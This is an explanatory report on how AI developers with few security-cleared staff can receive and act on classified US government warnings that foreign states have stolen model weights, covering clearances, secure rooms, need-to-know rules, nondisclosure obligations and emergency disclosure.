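# Acting on classified intrusion warnings in AI companies where few staff hold clearances

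## What a classified intrusion warning is

A classified intrusion warning is a notice from a government telling a company that an intruder has probably entered its computer systems. The law restricts who may see some or all of the notice. Such warnings exist because intelligence agencies sometimes learn of a theft before the victim does, often by watching the thief. *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector*, which Knake wrote during the first Trump administration, describes a classified Department of Defense network over which American defence contractors can receive intelligence on threats to their companies. AI developers now have technology that a foreign government might try as hard to copy as a defence contractor's.

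### Model weights and why a state would steal them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers little by little until the output is good. The result is a collection of files, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, estimated that the files for the largest models ran to terabytes.

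Training a leading model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which newer models have long since overtaken. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief still needs chips and has to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. But the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them. A stolen copy also runs without the restrictions and monitoring that a developer puts on its own service, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

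A state may want a model's weights for reasons beyond saving the cost of training. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, has called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. If a model made such a discovery, a government that held its weights could use the model to look for others.

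The companies probably could not keep a determined state out. Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level of RAND's five-level scale, according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, which summarises a Financial Times article that Reuters could not independently verify. Defences at that level should deter criminals but may not stop a sophisticated operation by a country such as China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, argued in the same article that they need access to classified threat assessments.

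There is less public evidence of actual thefts. TIME's *Exclusive Report* of 2025 described research by Edouard and Jeremie Harris, whose firm advises the US government on AI security. They had learned of one attack on a leading American company's AI data centre through conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators. The attackers stole intellectual property, which could mean model weights or something else.

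### Levels of classification and conditions of access

The main American rules on secrecy are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The expected damage sets the level:

- Confidential: damage to national security.
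- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The requirement of government ownership or control matters to a company under attack because the company owns its network logs. Its engineers may read them freely, even if the logs contain traces of the intruder that a classified report describes.

Some intelligence carries restrictions beyond its classification level. Agencies divide the most closely held material, called sensitive compartmented information, into compartments, often by source, and admit people to each one separately. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may not read the material in a compartment without being admitted to it, and those admitted must read it in a specially accredited room. The order also provides for special access programs, which have stricter rules than normal for information at the same level. An official may ordinarily create one only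 after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it. For intelligence sources and methods, that official is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. A warning drawn from an intercept or from access to a foreign network may well fall under such controls.

A person must meet three conditions to access classified information at any level. First, an agency must find the person eligible, a finding commonly called a security clearance. Under an older executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, that finding depends on a favourable assessment of a background investigation. Second, the person must sign an approved nondisclosure agreement.

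The third condition is need-to-know, which the 2009 order defines as a determination "within the executive branch" that a particular person requires specific information in order to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. A company therefore cannot make this determination for its own staff, however obvious the need looks from inside. Because the determination applies to specific information, a clearance does not give its holder a general right to read secrets. The purpose must also be governmental, so an official who briefs a private firm about its own servers must decide that the firm's defence assists some function of the government. That is not hard to argue when a foreign state is stealing a strategically important technology.

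The order has a narrow exception for emergencies. An agency head may authorise disclosure to otherwise ineligible people when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

### The four parts of a warning

Suppose NSA gains access to a foreign intelligence service's server and finds a fragment of an American company's model weights, along with the intruders' working notes. NSA now knows four things, some much more useful to the company than others.

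| Part of the warning | In the example | Use to the company |
|---|---|---|
| That an intrusion happened | Someone copied files from the store of model weights in early March | Tells it that there is something to look for, and roughly where and when |
| Who did it | A particular unit of the foreign service | Helps it judge how skilled and persistent the intruder will be |
| How the intruder did it | By logging in with a backup account's stolen password and sending the files out in small pieces to a rented server in Ohio | Tells engineers which account to disable, which traffic to block and what to search for in the logs |
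| How the government knows | NSA can read the foreign unit's server | None for the repair itself |

The company could start work with only the first and third parts. An engineer disables a stolen account the same way whether the thief works for a government or a criminal gang, and does not need to know that NSA is reading someone's server.

The server in Ohio is a realistic detail. In *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA's Rob Joyce*, an interview at the think tank CSIS, Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, explained that hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea almost never attack directly from home. They rent servers, often under false identities, or take over other people's devices, so that the attack appears to come from an American address.

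Such an address is not secret in itself. The hosting company knows it, and it may already be in the victim's logs. The harm would come if the foreign service found out that NSA has it. If the account, the date and the address appeared together only in the service's own notes, its officers would soon find the leak. They would then close it, and NSA would lose sight of the unit's other victims as well as this one. Under the Obama administration's 2009 order, officials may classify information to protect "sources and methods", the people, intercepts and techniques that produce intelligence. They may also classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the collection reveals something that the separate facts do not.

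Joyce drew the same distinction between a technical fact and its origin. "What we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it," he said, adding that the NSA had never separated the two in the past. He had changed his mind about this over more than thirty years at the agency, and he described protecting sources as part of its DNA, according to CyberScoop's *NSA cyber chief says Ukraine war is compelling more intelligence sharing*. Knake, however, reported that intelligence agencies argued more declassification and sharing could put technical sources and methods at risk.

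Both positions can be right, because the secret is not always confined to the fourth part. If the intruder used an unrepaired software flaw, the method may be sensitive too, and the 2009 order lists system vulnerabilities among its grounds for classification. If an allied service supplied the culprit's identity, the order presumes that unauthorised disclosure would cause damage. Even the fact of the intrusion can expose a source when only one source could have revealed it. Usually, though, the useful and secret parts are different, and intelligence officers can write a passage for wider release, known as a tear-line, that contains only the useful part.

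### Who delivers warnings, and in what form

American companies hear about intrusions mainly from NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

NSA collects much of the underlying intelligence. It intercepts foreign communications and breaks into adversaries' computers to learn what they intend and which tools and servers they use, as Knake described. It works with companies largely through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which Joyce said had grown from one company to 300, all volunteers, in a little over two years. The agency directly helps mainly defence contractors, according to NSA's *Our Vision*, so an AI developer without defence work is not an obvious client. In June 2026, an executive order gave NSA the task of determining which AI models have cyber capabilities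 advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That arrangement is voluntary and concerns what the models can do, but it brings the agency into contact with the companies that build them.

The FBI investigates intrusions inside the United States, and its agents are often the ones who call or visit a victim. CISA has the broadest responsibilities of the three, covering civilian federal agencies and the country's critical infrastructure. It uses intelligence from NSA.

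Most of what these agencies tell companies is unclassified. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) instructed the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that unclassified reports naming a specific target of a cyber threat were produced promptly, and called for a process to get those reports to the target quickly. An ordinary victim notification is also unclassified. An agent might tell the company that one of its machines has been in contact with a certain address since March, and the person who takes the call can forward the message to every engineer.

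The government can also warn a whole industry in public. In a September 2026 advisory, CISA, NSA and the FBI named six Chinese AI companies and accused them of large-scale "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). The agencies also assessed that the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity. Distillation does not involve copying weights, but the advisory shows that officials will sometimes publish both the culprit and the technique.

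The 2013 order limited classified reports to critical infrastructure operators authorised to receive them. Knake wrote that, in practice, agencies had to either declassify the information or deliver it in person to the few people at a company who held clearances. People briefed this way cannot forward the warning.

The meeting mainly gives companies a reason to care. Joyce told CSIS that companies see so much malicious activity that they often do not know what to concentrate on, and he considered context the most useful thing NSA could offer in a classified exchange. On his account, once a company understands why a particular trace matters and is urgent, its engineers can work with NSA on the addresses and malicious software in unclassified form.

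### Hearing the warning and repairing the systems

Removing an intruder from an AI company takes many people. They have to search the logs of the systems that store the weights, replace passwords and keys, rebuild machines, and reduce the number of people and programs with access. Each job falls to engineers who know the system, and where few staff hold clearances, hardly any of those engineers will have one.

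Joyce, speaking from the government's side, said that when NSA gives a company classified information, the recipient may be entitled to hear it, but the people who would have to act on it usually are not. A security chief who learns a classified network address in a briefing also cannot enter it into the company's firewall or search tool, because those systems are not approved to hold classified information and uncleared staff can read what is in them. Entering the address would be an unauthorised disclosure, even if done to stop the theft.

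NSA prefers to remove the classified details before sharing the information with a company, which Joyce in 2023 still called "a pretty manual process". Until someone has done that, or when nobody can do it without exposing the source, the employees who have heard the warning can't repair the systems themselves and aren't allowed to share it with the colleagues who can.

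## What a company needs before it can receive the warning

Before anyone at an AI developer can hear a classified warning, the government has to find that person eligible and provide a suitable place to talk. Usually it also has to clear the company. Defence contractors routinely go through this process because their work requires it. An AI developer that starts on the day the government discovers a theft could spend most of a year on it, unless an agency uses one of the available shortcuts.

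### The facility clearance

A facility clearance is a government finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. It covers a legal entity, not a building. The rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps up to date online as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers the system for contractors of the Department of Defense and of other agencies that have agreements with the department. The conditions for a clearance, as of July 2026, are in the manual's section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

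A company cannot apply for its own clearance. It needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act at any stage of a contract or agreement, including bidding, when the company must see classified information to take part. The access must also meet a legitimate need of the US government or a foreign government.

The company itself must be organised under American law, operate in the United States and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It must appoint three officers, all of whom need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's own:

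- a senior management official, who is accountable for running the facility;
- a facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified information;
- an insider threat official, who runs a programme to detect employees who might misuse their access.

One employee may hold more than one of these posts. The manual requires the senior management official to make decisions based on "classified threat reporting", and the same sentence also refers to the possible effects of losing classified information. The official's duty is to protect the government's secrets held at the company. It doesn't cover model weights, which are the company's own secret, so it falls short of what an AI developer under attack would want.

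The government also examines other people with power over the company, such as a majority owner or a director who can influence its management. It may require them to hold clearances, or it may let the board pass a formal resolution excluding them from access to classified information. An excluded director could not read a classified warning, even one about the theft of the company's most valuable asset.

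The agency reviews foreign ownership separately. The company declares its foreign interests on a standard form, and the agency decides whether foreign ownership, control or influence is so great that a clearance would harm the national interest. A special security agreement, which restricts the foreign owner's influence, can sometimes satisfy the agency. Even then, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the system, the company can't have access to compartmented intelligence until the agency controlling that intelligence agrees. Compartmented intelligence is among the most sensitive material, and a warning drawn from an intercept is likely to include it.

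A company with a facility clearance needs separate government approval of how it will protect classified documents before it can keep them. Without that approval, cleared employees can read a document at a government site but cannot take it back to the office. To process classified information on its own computers, the company must also appoint a cleared manager for those systems and get government authorisation to use them.

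All this suits a company that sells to the government, but a developer that doesn't has no obvious sponsor. A limited clearance would fit a warning better. An agency can request one for "a single, narrowly defined contract, agreement, or circumstance", and it covers only that agency's own classified information. The agency must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the clearance ends when the need does. The company must still meet the other conditions, including clearances for its officers. The government may also grant an interim clearance while investigations continue, entirely at its discretion.

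### How long clearances take

DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances, and Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline". DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and, according to figures from December 2025, returns 67% of them as incomplete. If government funding lapses, the agency defers facility clearances until funding returns unless the contract supports activities exempt from the shutdown, according to its *NISP Notification*. To claim that exemption, the sponsoring agency has to send a letter from a senior official describing the compelling need.

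Clearance times for individuals are better documented. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that the fastest 90% of contractor cases took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in December 2025. Contractors waited longer than government staff. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, from PAC, the interagency council responsible for vetting reform, puts the same measure at 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret when civil servants, military personnel and contractors are counted together.

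Those numbers leave out the slowest tenth of cases. DCSA has since started reporting the average for all contractor cases, which ClearanceJobs gave as 243 days for Top Secret. The background investigation took 97 of those days, and adjudication, in which officials review the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance, took 126. For Secret clearances, the investigation took 59 days and adjudication took 117. Speeding up investigations alone would therefore not shorten the wait by much.

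Suppose an intruder copied a company's weights in early March, and an agency immediately began processing the company's security chief for a Top Secret clearance. If processing took the average time, the chief could hear the warning at the end of October.

The official figures may be unreliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found that 86% of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate and that a third of it was off by more than 20%. The same post reports that DCSA's open cases fell from about 259,000 in mid-2024 to about 101,000 in early 2026, which may lead to shorter waits.

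### The secure room

A company with storage approval can keep ordinary classified documents in an approved safe, but compartmented intelligence needs an accredited room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2010), requires all American intelligence agencies to store, process and discuss such intelligence only in these rooms. An official who phones a security chief with a compartmented warning, or explains it in the company's boardroom, breaks the directive even if the chief holds every necessary clearance.

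The head of an intelligence agency, or an official with delegated authority, accredits each room before anyone may use it. The agency head can waive some physical requirements for a documented need. The accrediting official may request a waiver but not grant one.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) describes how to build such a facility. The walls, doors and vents have to keep speech from being understood outside. In one test, technicians close the doors, place a loudspeaker six feet from a wall, play sound as loud as a raised voice and measure what gets through at several points. If the construction doesn't block enough sound, the builders can install noise generators and turn them up until nobody outside can make out a conversation. Telephone and data cables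 should enter through a single opening, and installers must label each cable and remove or disable unused ones. After accreditation, officials inspect the room at least every five years.

A company cannot avoid this work by ordering a ready-made room. The specification warns that manufacturers' claims to meet the required standard "may not be accurate", and the accrediting official still has to check the unit. It advises builders to agree their security plans with that official before they design anything or order materials. A developer that starts this work after learning of an intrusion will not have its own secure room within days.

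The official who accredits a SCIF decides which devices may enter, according to how easily they could record or transmit. Smartphones are in the highest-risk group. Inside the United States, a smartphone may enter only after a risk assessment and measures that reduce the risk to a low level. Memory sticks and other storage devices are also restricted. The room may contain unclassified telephones and computers, but only if they are approved and installed so that nobody outside can switch them on or listen through them. Visitors from an AI company should expect to leave their phones and laptops outside.

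Notes on compartmented intelligence are themselves compartmented intelligence, so they have to stay in the room where the security chief reads the warning. To act on the warning, the chief has to remember it, which is difficult if it contains a long network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file.

Checking the warning against the company's logs is harder still. In the example of the server in Ohio, the chief wants to know whether any machine that stores the weights sent data to a particular address in early March. The address cannot leave the room, so the chief would have to bring the logs in. Before the chief could load them from a drive onto a classified computer, someone would have to approve the drive, and the computer's managers would have to agree to accept data from a network that a foreign service may have penetrated. An agency analyst who already had a copy of the logs could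 run the search instead. Even then, a list of the matching entries would reveal the secret address, so it would have to stay in the room until an official agreed to release it.

### Routes for a company that has neither

An agency can hold the meeting in its own secure room. If it has none near the company, it may be able to borrow one, because the 2010 directive requires intelligence agencies to build and run such rooms so that other agencies can use them. Even in a secure room, the visitor still needs permission to hear the warning.

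An agency can grant an individual access to classified information without clearing the company. The manual states that it does not limit agencies' power to grant access to "any individual designated by them", and that such access is outside the industrial security system. This is the legal basis for a temporary read-in, in which an agency briefs someone on one matter and ends the access when the matter is over. An agency can therefore warn a single security chief despite the rule that employees must wait for their company's clearance.

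Anyone being read in must still meet the three conditions that apply to everyone: eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know. An agency can act quickly if the person already holds a suitable clearance, perhaps from an earlier career in government. Otherwise it has to investigate the person first or rely on the narrow emergency exception for threats to life or the homeland. The company also depends on one person, so if the chief resigns or falls ill, the agency has to start again with someone else.

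The Department of Homeland Security has a separate programme for private companies. It began with the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which set up a system for sharing classified information with state, local and tribal governments and the private sector. In its 2013 order on critical infrastructure, the administration told the department to speed up clearances for suitable staff at companies that own or operate that infrastructure.

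The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) extended the programme to information-sharing organisations, whose members exchange details of cyber threats. The department may sign voluntary agreements with these organisations and decide whether they and their members are eligible for the necessary personnel and facility clearances. The department also takes on duties like those of a facility security officer, so a small company does not need its own security office.

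AI developers appear able to qualify. Under the 2015 order, companies may form a group based on a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to an emerging threat. A statute on Homeland Security clearances, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". A developer could therefore take part even if the government did not class its models as critical infrastructure. However, the department decides, and the order gives no company a right to demand a clearance.

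The programme also might not help with the most secret warnings. The 2015 order leaves the Director of National Intelligence in control of compartmented intelligence, so someone Homeland Security had cleared to read Secret reports would need separate permission to hear about an intrusion that NSA discovered by reading a foreign service's server.

Britain's system is similar to the American one. A company that keeps material classified SECRET or above on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance (formerly called List X status) and needs a sponsor to apply. A British AI developer with no government work would face much the same difficulty as an American one.

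### What AI companies have built

American companies may not use a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, but they may advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance. Job postings are therefore a useful source on how far AI developers have got with clearances.

OpenAI was planning a large operation by the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Head of Industrial Security* (2025) advertised for someone to run a programme across San Francisco, Washington and New York, including the design and accreditation of several secure rooms. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes a later stage of the work, which covers compartmented intelligence and special access programs. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility, current access to compartmented intelligence and a recent polygraph test. By hiring such people, OpenAI avoids waiting months for the government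 to vet a newcomer. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* advertises a post managing a "high-volume" queue of employees' clearance and access requests.

Anthropic had a much smaller team. Its *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, a job advertisement circulating in August 2026, describes the post as "the second hire on the industrial security team since the program's inception". The new employee would handle clearances for defence and intelligence contracts and back up the facility security officer. A team of two can manage clearances for a few contracts, but it would be stretched if an agency suddenly wanted to brief a dozen security engineers.

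The Pentagon has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which raises the question of whether the company kept its clearances. The government decides on such designations and on facility clearances separately. Under the regulations in the eCFR, it may revoke a clearance if a company cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules, and may terminate it if the company no longer needs access. A company must also not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". The designation could affect a clearance under this last condition, or if it led Anthropic to lose the contracts that justified its access. The August 2026 advertisement describes the team as responsible for the company's facility clearances and classified contracts. That suggests a working programme, although a job advertisement cannot prove that a particular clearance was still valid.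 If Anthropic lost its clearances, an agency could still warn one of its employees through a read-in.

Both companies have also recruited former government security officials. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

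Board members and advisers who have served in government know how agencies handle secrets and whom to call when something looks wrong. An agency may also find them easier to clear than an engineer with no government history. But their past service does not give them access to a new warning, and they do not run the systems that store the model weights.

The clearance offices exist mainly to serve government customers. OpenAI's specialist is there to get employees the approvals "required to support classified programs", and according to Anthropic's advertisement, the work maintains the company's ability to do classified work for the US government. So the people with clearances will tend to be those who work on government contracts, and the engineers who control access to the weights may never have needed a clearance. The government also assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately,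 so a developer could hold its clearance in a subsidiary that sells to the Pentagon while the parent keeps the weights.

One duty in OpenAI's 2025 advertisement for a head of industrial security is closer to receiving a warning. The hire would liaise with the government so that OpenAI heard of possible threats in good time and the right teams received the information securely. An agency would then have someone at OpenAI to contact, but that person could not pass a classified warning to a team without clearances.

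## Which people inside the company may be told

A security chief who has heard a classified warning may repeat it only to someone who also holds a suitable clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information. Government records show who meets the first two conditions, but someone has to decide whether a colleague needs to hear a particular warning.

### Who decides need-to-know

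The 2009 order on classified information, in govinfo's text, lets the executive branch decide who may be told. The rules for cleared contractors delegate part of that decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acronyms and Definitions*, "an authorized holder of classified information" decides whether someone else needs it for tasks essential to a classified contract or program. The holder can be a company employee, so a security chief can show a classified document to a cleared colleague who needs it for a contract they both work on.

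The contractor rules let the security chief bring in cleared staff only under a classified contract, a term that includes any agreement requiring access to classified information. If an agency delivers its warning under an agreement that also covers the repair, the chief may be able to bring in a cleared engineer. If the agency briefed the chief as an individual, outside the industrial security system, the rules don't give the chief this power. For compartmented intelligence and special access programs, the government authority in charge decides each person's access.

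The agency that delivers the warning may also need permission from the agency that wrote it. If NSA wrote the report and the FBI briefs the company, the 2009 order normally lets the FBI share the report with eligible people at a critical infrastructure company without asking NSA. But NSA can mark the report as requiring its prior authorisation, and the FBI must then ask NSA before telling anyone else.

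Neither a clearance nor seniority establishes need-to-know. An engineer who will carry out the repair may have a better case for hearing the warning than the chief executive. Permission to see the company's own secrets doesn't establish need-to-know either, because the company grants that permission itself. For example, being trusted with the model weights doesn't give an engineer the right to read a classified government report about their theft.

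A company can't avoid this problem by having its whole security team cleared in advance. Under the industrial security manual in the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors must request as few clearances as their work requires and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees".

### What the nondisclosure agreement forbids

Before the briefing, the security chief signs Standard Form 312, the U.S. government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The agreement is between the security chief and the United States, so the company's chief executive cannot waive it or order the security chief to break it.

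The signer promises never to disclose classified information unless the responsible agency has given written permission in advance or the signer has officially verified that the government has authorised the recipient to receive it. A colleague's word that he has a clearance does not count as official verification.

The agreement covers spoken information and unmarked documents. Under the 2009 order, a paraphrase of classified information is also classified. In the Ohio server example, a security chief who told an engineer that "someone has been using the backup account since March" would be disclosing the warning, just as if they had handed over the report.

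Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorised official before repeating it. The question will come up often, because the company may discover the same facts independently. If an engineer finds the Ohio address in the company's logs, the engineers can discuss it freely. The security chief can join in, but cannot tell them it is the address in the warning.

These duties continue after the briefing and after the chief leaves the company, unless the government releases him or her in writing. A signer who breaches them can lose every clearance and any position of trust that requires one. The government can also ask a court to prohibit a disclosure and can claim any money the signer makes from one.

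The form lists several federal statutes that make some disclosures crimes, but two of them do not apply to signers from outside government. Section 798 of the criminal code, which protects communications intelligence, is the closest fit for a warning drawn from an intercept. Violating it carries up to ten years in prison.

The agreement doesn't override laws that protect reports to Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within an agency. A security chief who thinks an agency is dangerously slow to release a warning might complain to either one. But several of the laws named in the agreement protect government employees or members of the armed forces, so someone at a private company should get legal advice first.

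The simplest precaution is for the security chief to ask during the briefing what they may tell uncleared staff, and to get the answer in writing. The chief should also ask whether the briefing itself is secret, since even saying "I heard something classified this morning" may reveal too much.

### The chief executive, the board and the company's lawyer

Suppose the repair requires shutting down the main store of model weights for two days, and only the chief executive, who has no clearance, can approve it. The security chief can't explain why the shutdown is needed, but can recommend it, describe its cost and the damage a thief could do, and point to weaknesses in the company's own systems. If the agency agrees, the security chief can also suggest that the chief executive call a named official.

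That official may be able to brief the chief executive. Under the manual, the government can grant temporary eligibility for up to a year while it completes an investigation, if it has found nothing adverse. Compartmented intelligence still requires separate approval.

Even a company with a facility clearance may have a chief executive who cannot be told about the warning. For instance, a newly appointed chief executive may be temporarily excluded from classified information while waiting for a clearance. Another cleared employee must then be able to carry out the chief executive's duties under the manual, but those duties concern the government's secrets and don't include shutting down the company's own servers.

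The company can give its security chief standing authority to shut down certain systems for a limited time. It doesn't need the government's permission, because it owns the systems. The chief executive could still end a shutdown, but would not have to approve one without knowing the reason.

Directors have no special right to hear the warning either. A board can exclude a director from Top Secret information while leaving them eligible for Secret, so some directors may be able to hear more than others. If a foreign investor is entitled to a board seat, the government may require a security control agreement, under which at least one outside director must be an American citizen with a clearance. That director might be the quickest to brief. The security chief can ask the rest of the board for money and authority and discuss threats that are already public.

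Legal privilege doesn't entitle a company's lawyers to classified information. An in-house lawyer must meet the same conditions as any other employee. The rules are stricter for outside lawyers hired solely to represent the company in a court case. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information* prohibits a contractor from disclosing classified information to them unless the agency responsible for that information specifically authorises it.

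The security chief can still show a lawyer the blank nondisclosure form and ask what it forbids. The chief can also ask general questions, such as when the company would have to tell customers about a theft. But describing an imaginary company with the same backup account, dates and server would disclose the warning.

### Cleared engineers and outside specialists

The contractor rules let the company share classified information with cleared employees only when they need it for a classified contract. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for an unrelated government contract doesn't qualify, because repairing the company's own weight store isn't part of that contract. The security chief should therefore ask the agency to approve the engineer for this warning. The engineer already has the clearance, which takes longest to obtain, and could start as soon as the agency agreed. Until then, the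 chief can give the engineer the same instructions as everyone else.

Companies often hire an outside firm to investigate a break-in. The security chief may share the warning with that firm only if the firm has a facility clearance at the right level and needs the information for work under a classified contract. The developer cannot apply for clearances for the firm's employees, but it can apply for clearances for its own consultants, whom the manual treats as employees for security purposes. Hiring one specialist as a consultant may therefore be easier than hiring a firm.

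An outside firm without clearances can still do much of the work. The security chief can hire it to look for signs of theft over the past year on every system that holds model weights. If it finds the stolen account, that finding belongs to the company, so the uncleared engineers can act on it. The search will take longer because the chief can't tell the investigators where to look.

### An engineer who may be the insider

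The warning may suggest that one of the engineers who would normally carry out the repair helped the intruder. The security chief doesn't have to share the warning with that engineer, even one who has a clearance, and can ask the agency not to brief them.

The manual requires cleared companies to run an insider threat programme, but it defines insiders as "cleared contractor personnel". An uncleared engineer who can copy the weights falls outside that definition, so the company needs its own way to watch for misuse. The insider threat official, who must have a clearance, is a sensible second person for the agency to brief.

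The security chief can include a suspected engineer in any instruction to the whole team, such as an order to change passwords that evening. Suspending only that engineer's access might alert the engineer and whoever is behind the theft, so the chief should talk to the agency first.

In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible service. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about an employee's access. This would protect the source, but an innocent engineer could lose access to the work without ever learning what the suspicion was, and the company could not judge whether the suspicion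 was justified.

### Employees who are not American citizens

A foreign national who runs the affected system may be the hardest person to brief. Under the manual, a non-citizen can receive only a limited access authorisation, and only in rare cases. It requires that a specific government contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills, that no suitable American citizen is readily available, and that a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

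Even a non-citizen who receives an authorisation can't see anything above Secret, any "intelligence information", or anything the government has not approved for release to that person's own country. A non-citizen engineer therefore would not be allowed to see a warning based on spying, however badly the company needed their help. Non-citizens can't get temporary eligibility either. The same limits apply to engineers with green cards, who are permanent US residents.

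These limits matter a great deal to AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, who may be eligible for clearances, and it covers researchers rather than the engineers who look after servers. No public figures show how many people at each company are non-citizens.

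Separating staff by nationality can be hard. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to the models worldwide and stopped its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. The restriction was an export control, not a rule about clearances, but a company that excluded every non-citizen from a repair could also be short of people who knew the system.

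The security chief doesn't have to exclude uncleared foreign engineers from the response. They can search the company's logs, replace passwords and rebuild machines, because none of this requires access to the government's information. The chief can explain what needs doing and discuss anything the company has found for itself. Careful vetting may give the company more confidence in these engineers, but it does not replace a clearance.

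### When an emergency allows disclosure

The emergency exception in section 4.2(b) of the 2009 order lets an agency brief people who don't meet the usual conditions. It applies to "an imminent threat to life" and to disclosures made "in defense of the homeland". The agency head, or someone the head designates, decides whether to use it. The security chief can ask for an emergency disclosure but cannot authorise one.

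The implementing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations require the agency to:

- disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible;
- tell recipients what is classified and how to protect it, and have them sign a nondisclosure agreement;
- keep any documents in government hands, except in extraordinary circumstances;
- notify the agency that produced the information within 72 hours if it can, and within 30 days at the latest.

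The information remains classified, so the recipients can't pass it on. The Department of Homeland Security's version of the procedure shortens the final deadline to seven days. *Emergency release of classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the department's officials disclose the information before collecting the signature if the emergency requires immediate disclosure. An agency with a similar procedure could brief an engineer within minutes of deciding to do so.

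It is uncertain whether the theft of model weights would qualify. A stolen model might eventually help someone build a weapon, but that threat to life would usually be too remote to call imminent at the time of the theft. "Defense of the homeland" is a more promising basis, because the order doesn't define the phrase or limit it to military attacks. An official could argue that it covers stopping a foreign state from taking a technology with military uses.

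The order also permits disclosure only in an emergency and only when it is necessary. If the intruder finished copying the weights months ago, telling another engineer will not recover them. If the agency can write an unclassified version in an hour, it has little reason to disclose the classified one. The strongest case for disclosure would be a theft still in progress that only an uncleared engineer could stop, using a detail the agency could not declassify in time. That engineer could in principle be a foreign national, since the wording doesn't exclude non-citizens, but an agency would probably hesitate to reveal intelligence to one.

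### How many people should know

Agencies have good reasons to tell as few people as possible. Knake noted that some five million Americans already held clearances when he wrote, and that giving more people access could lead to leaks like those by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. Both had authorised access to the information they released. One of the people briefed at the company might also be working for the attacker.

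Telling staff could also alert the intruder, who may be able to read the company's email and internal chat. If he learns that the company knows, he can delete evidence, switch to an account nobody has found, or copy whatever he hasn't yet taken. His employers may also wonder how the company found out.

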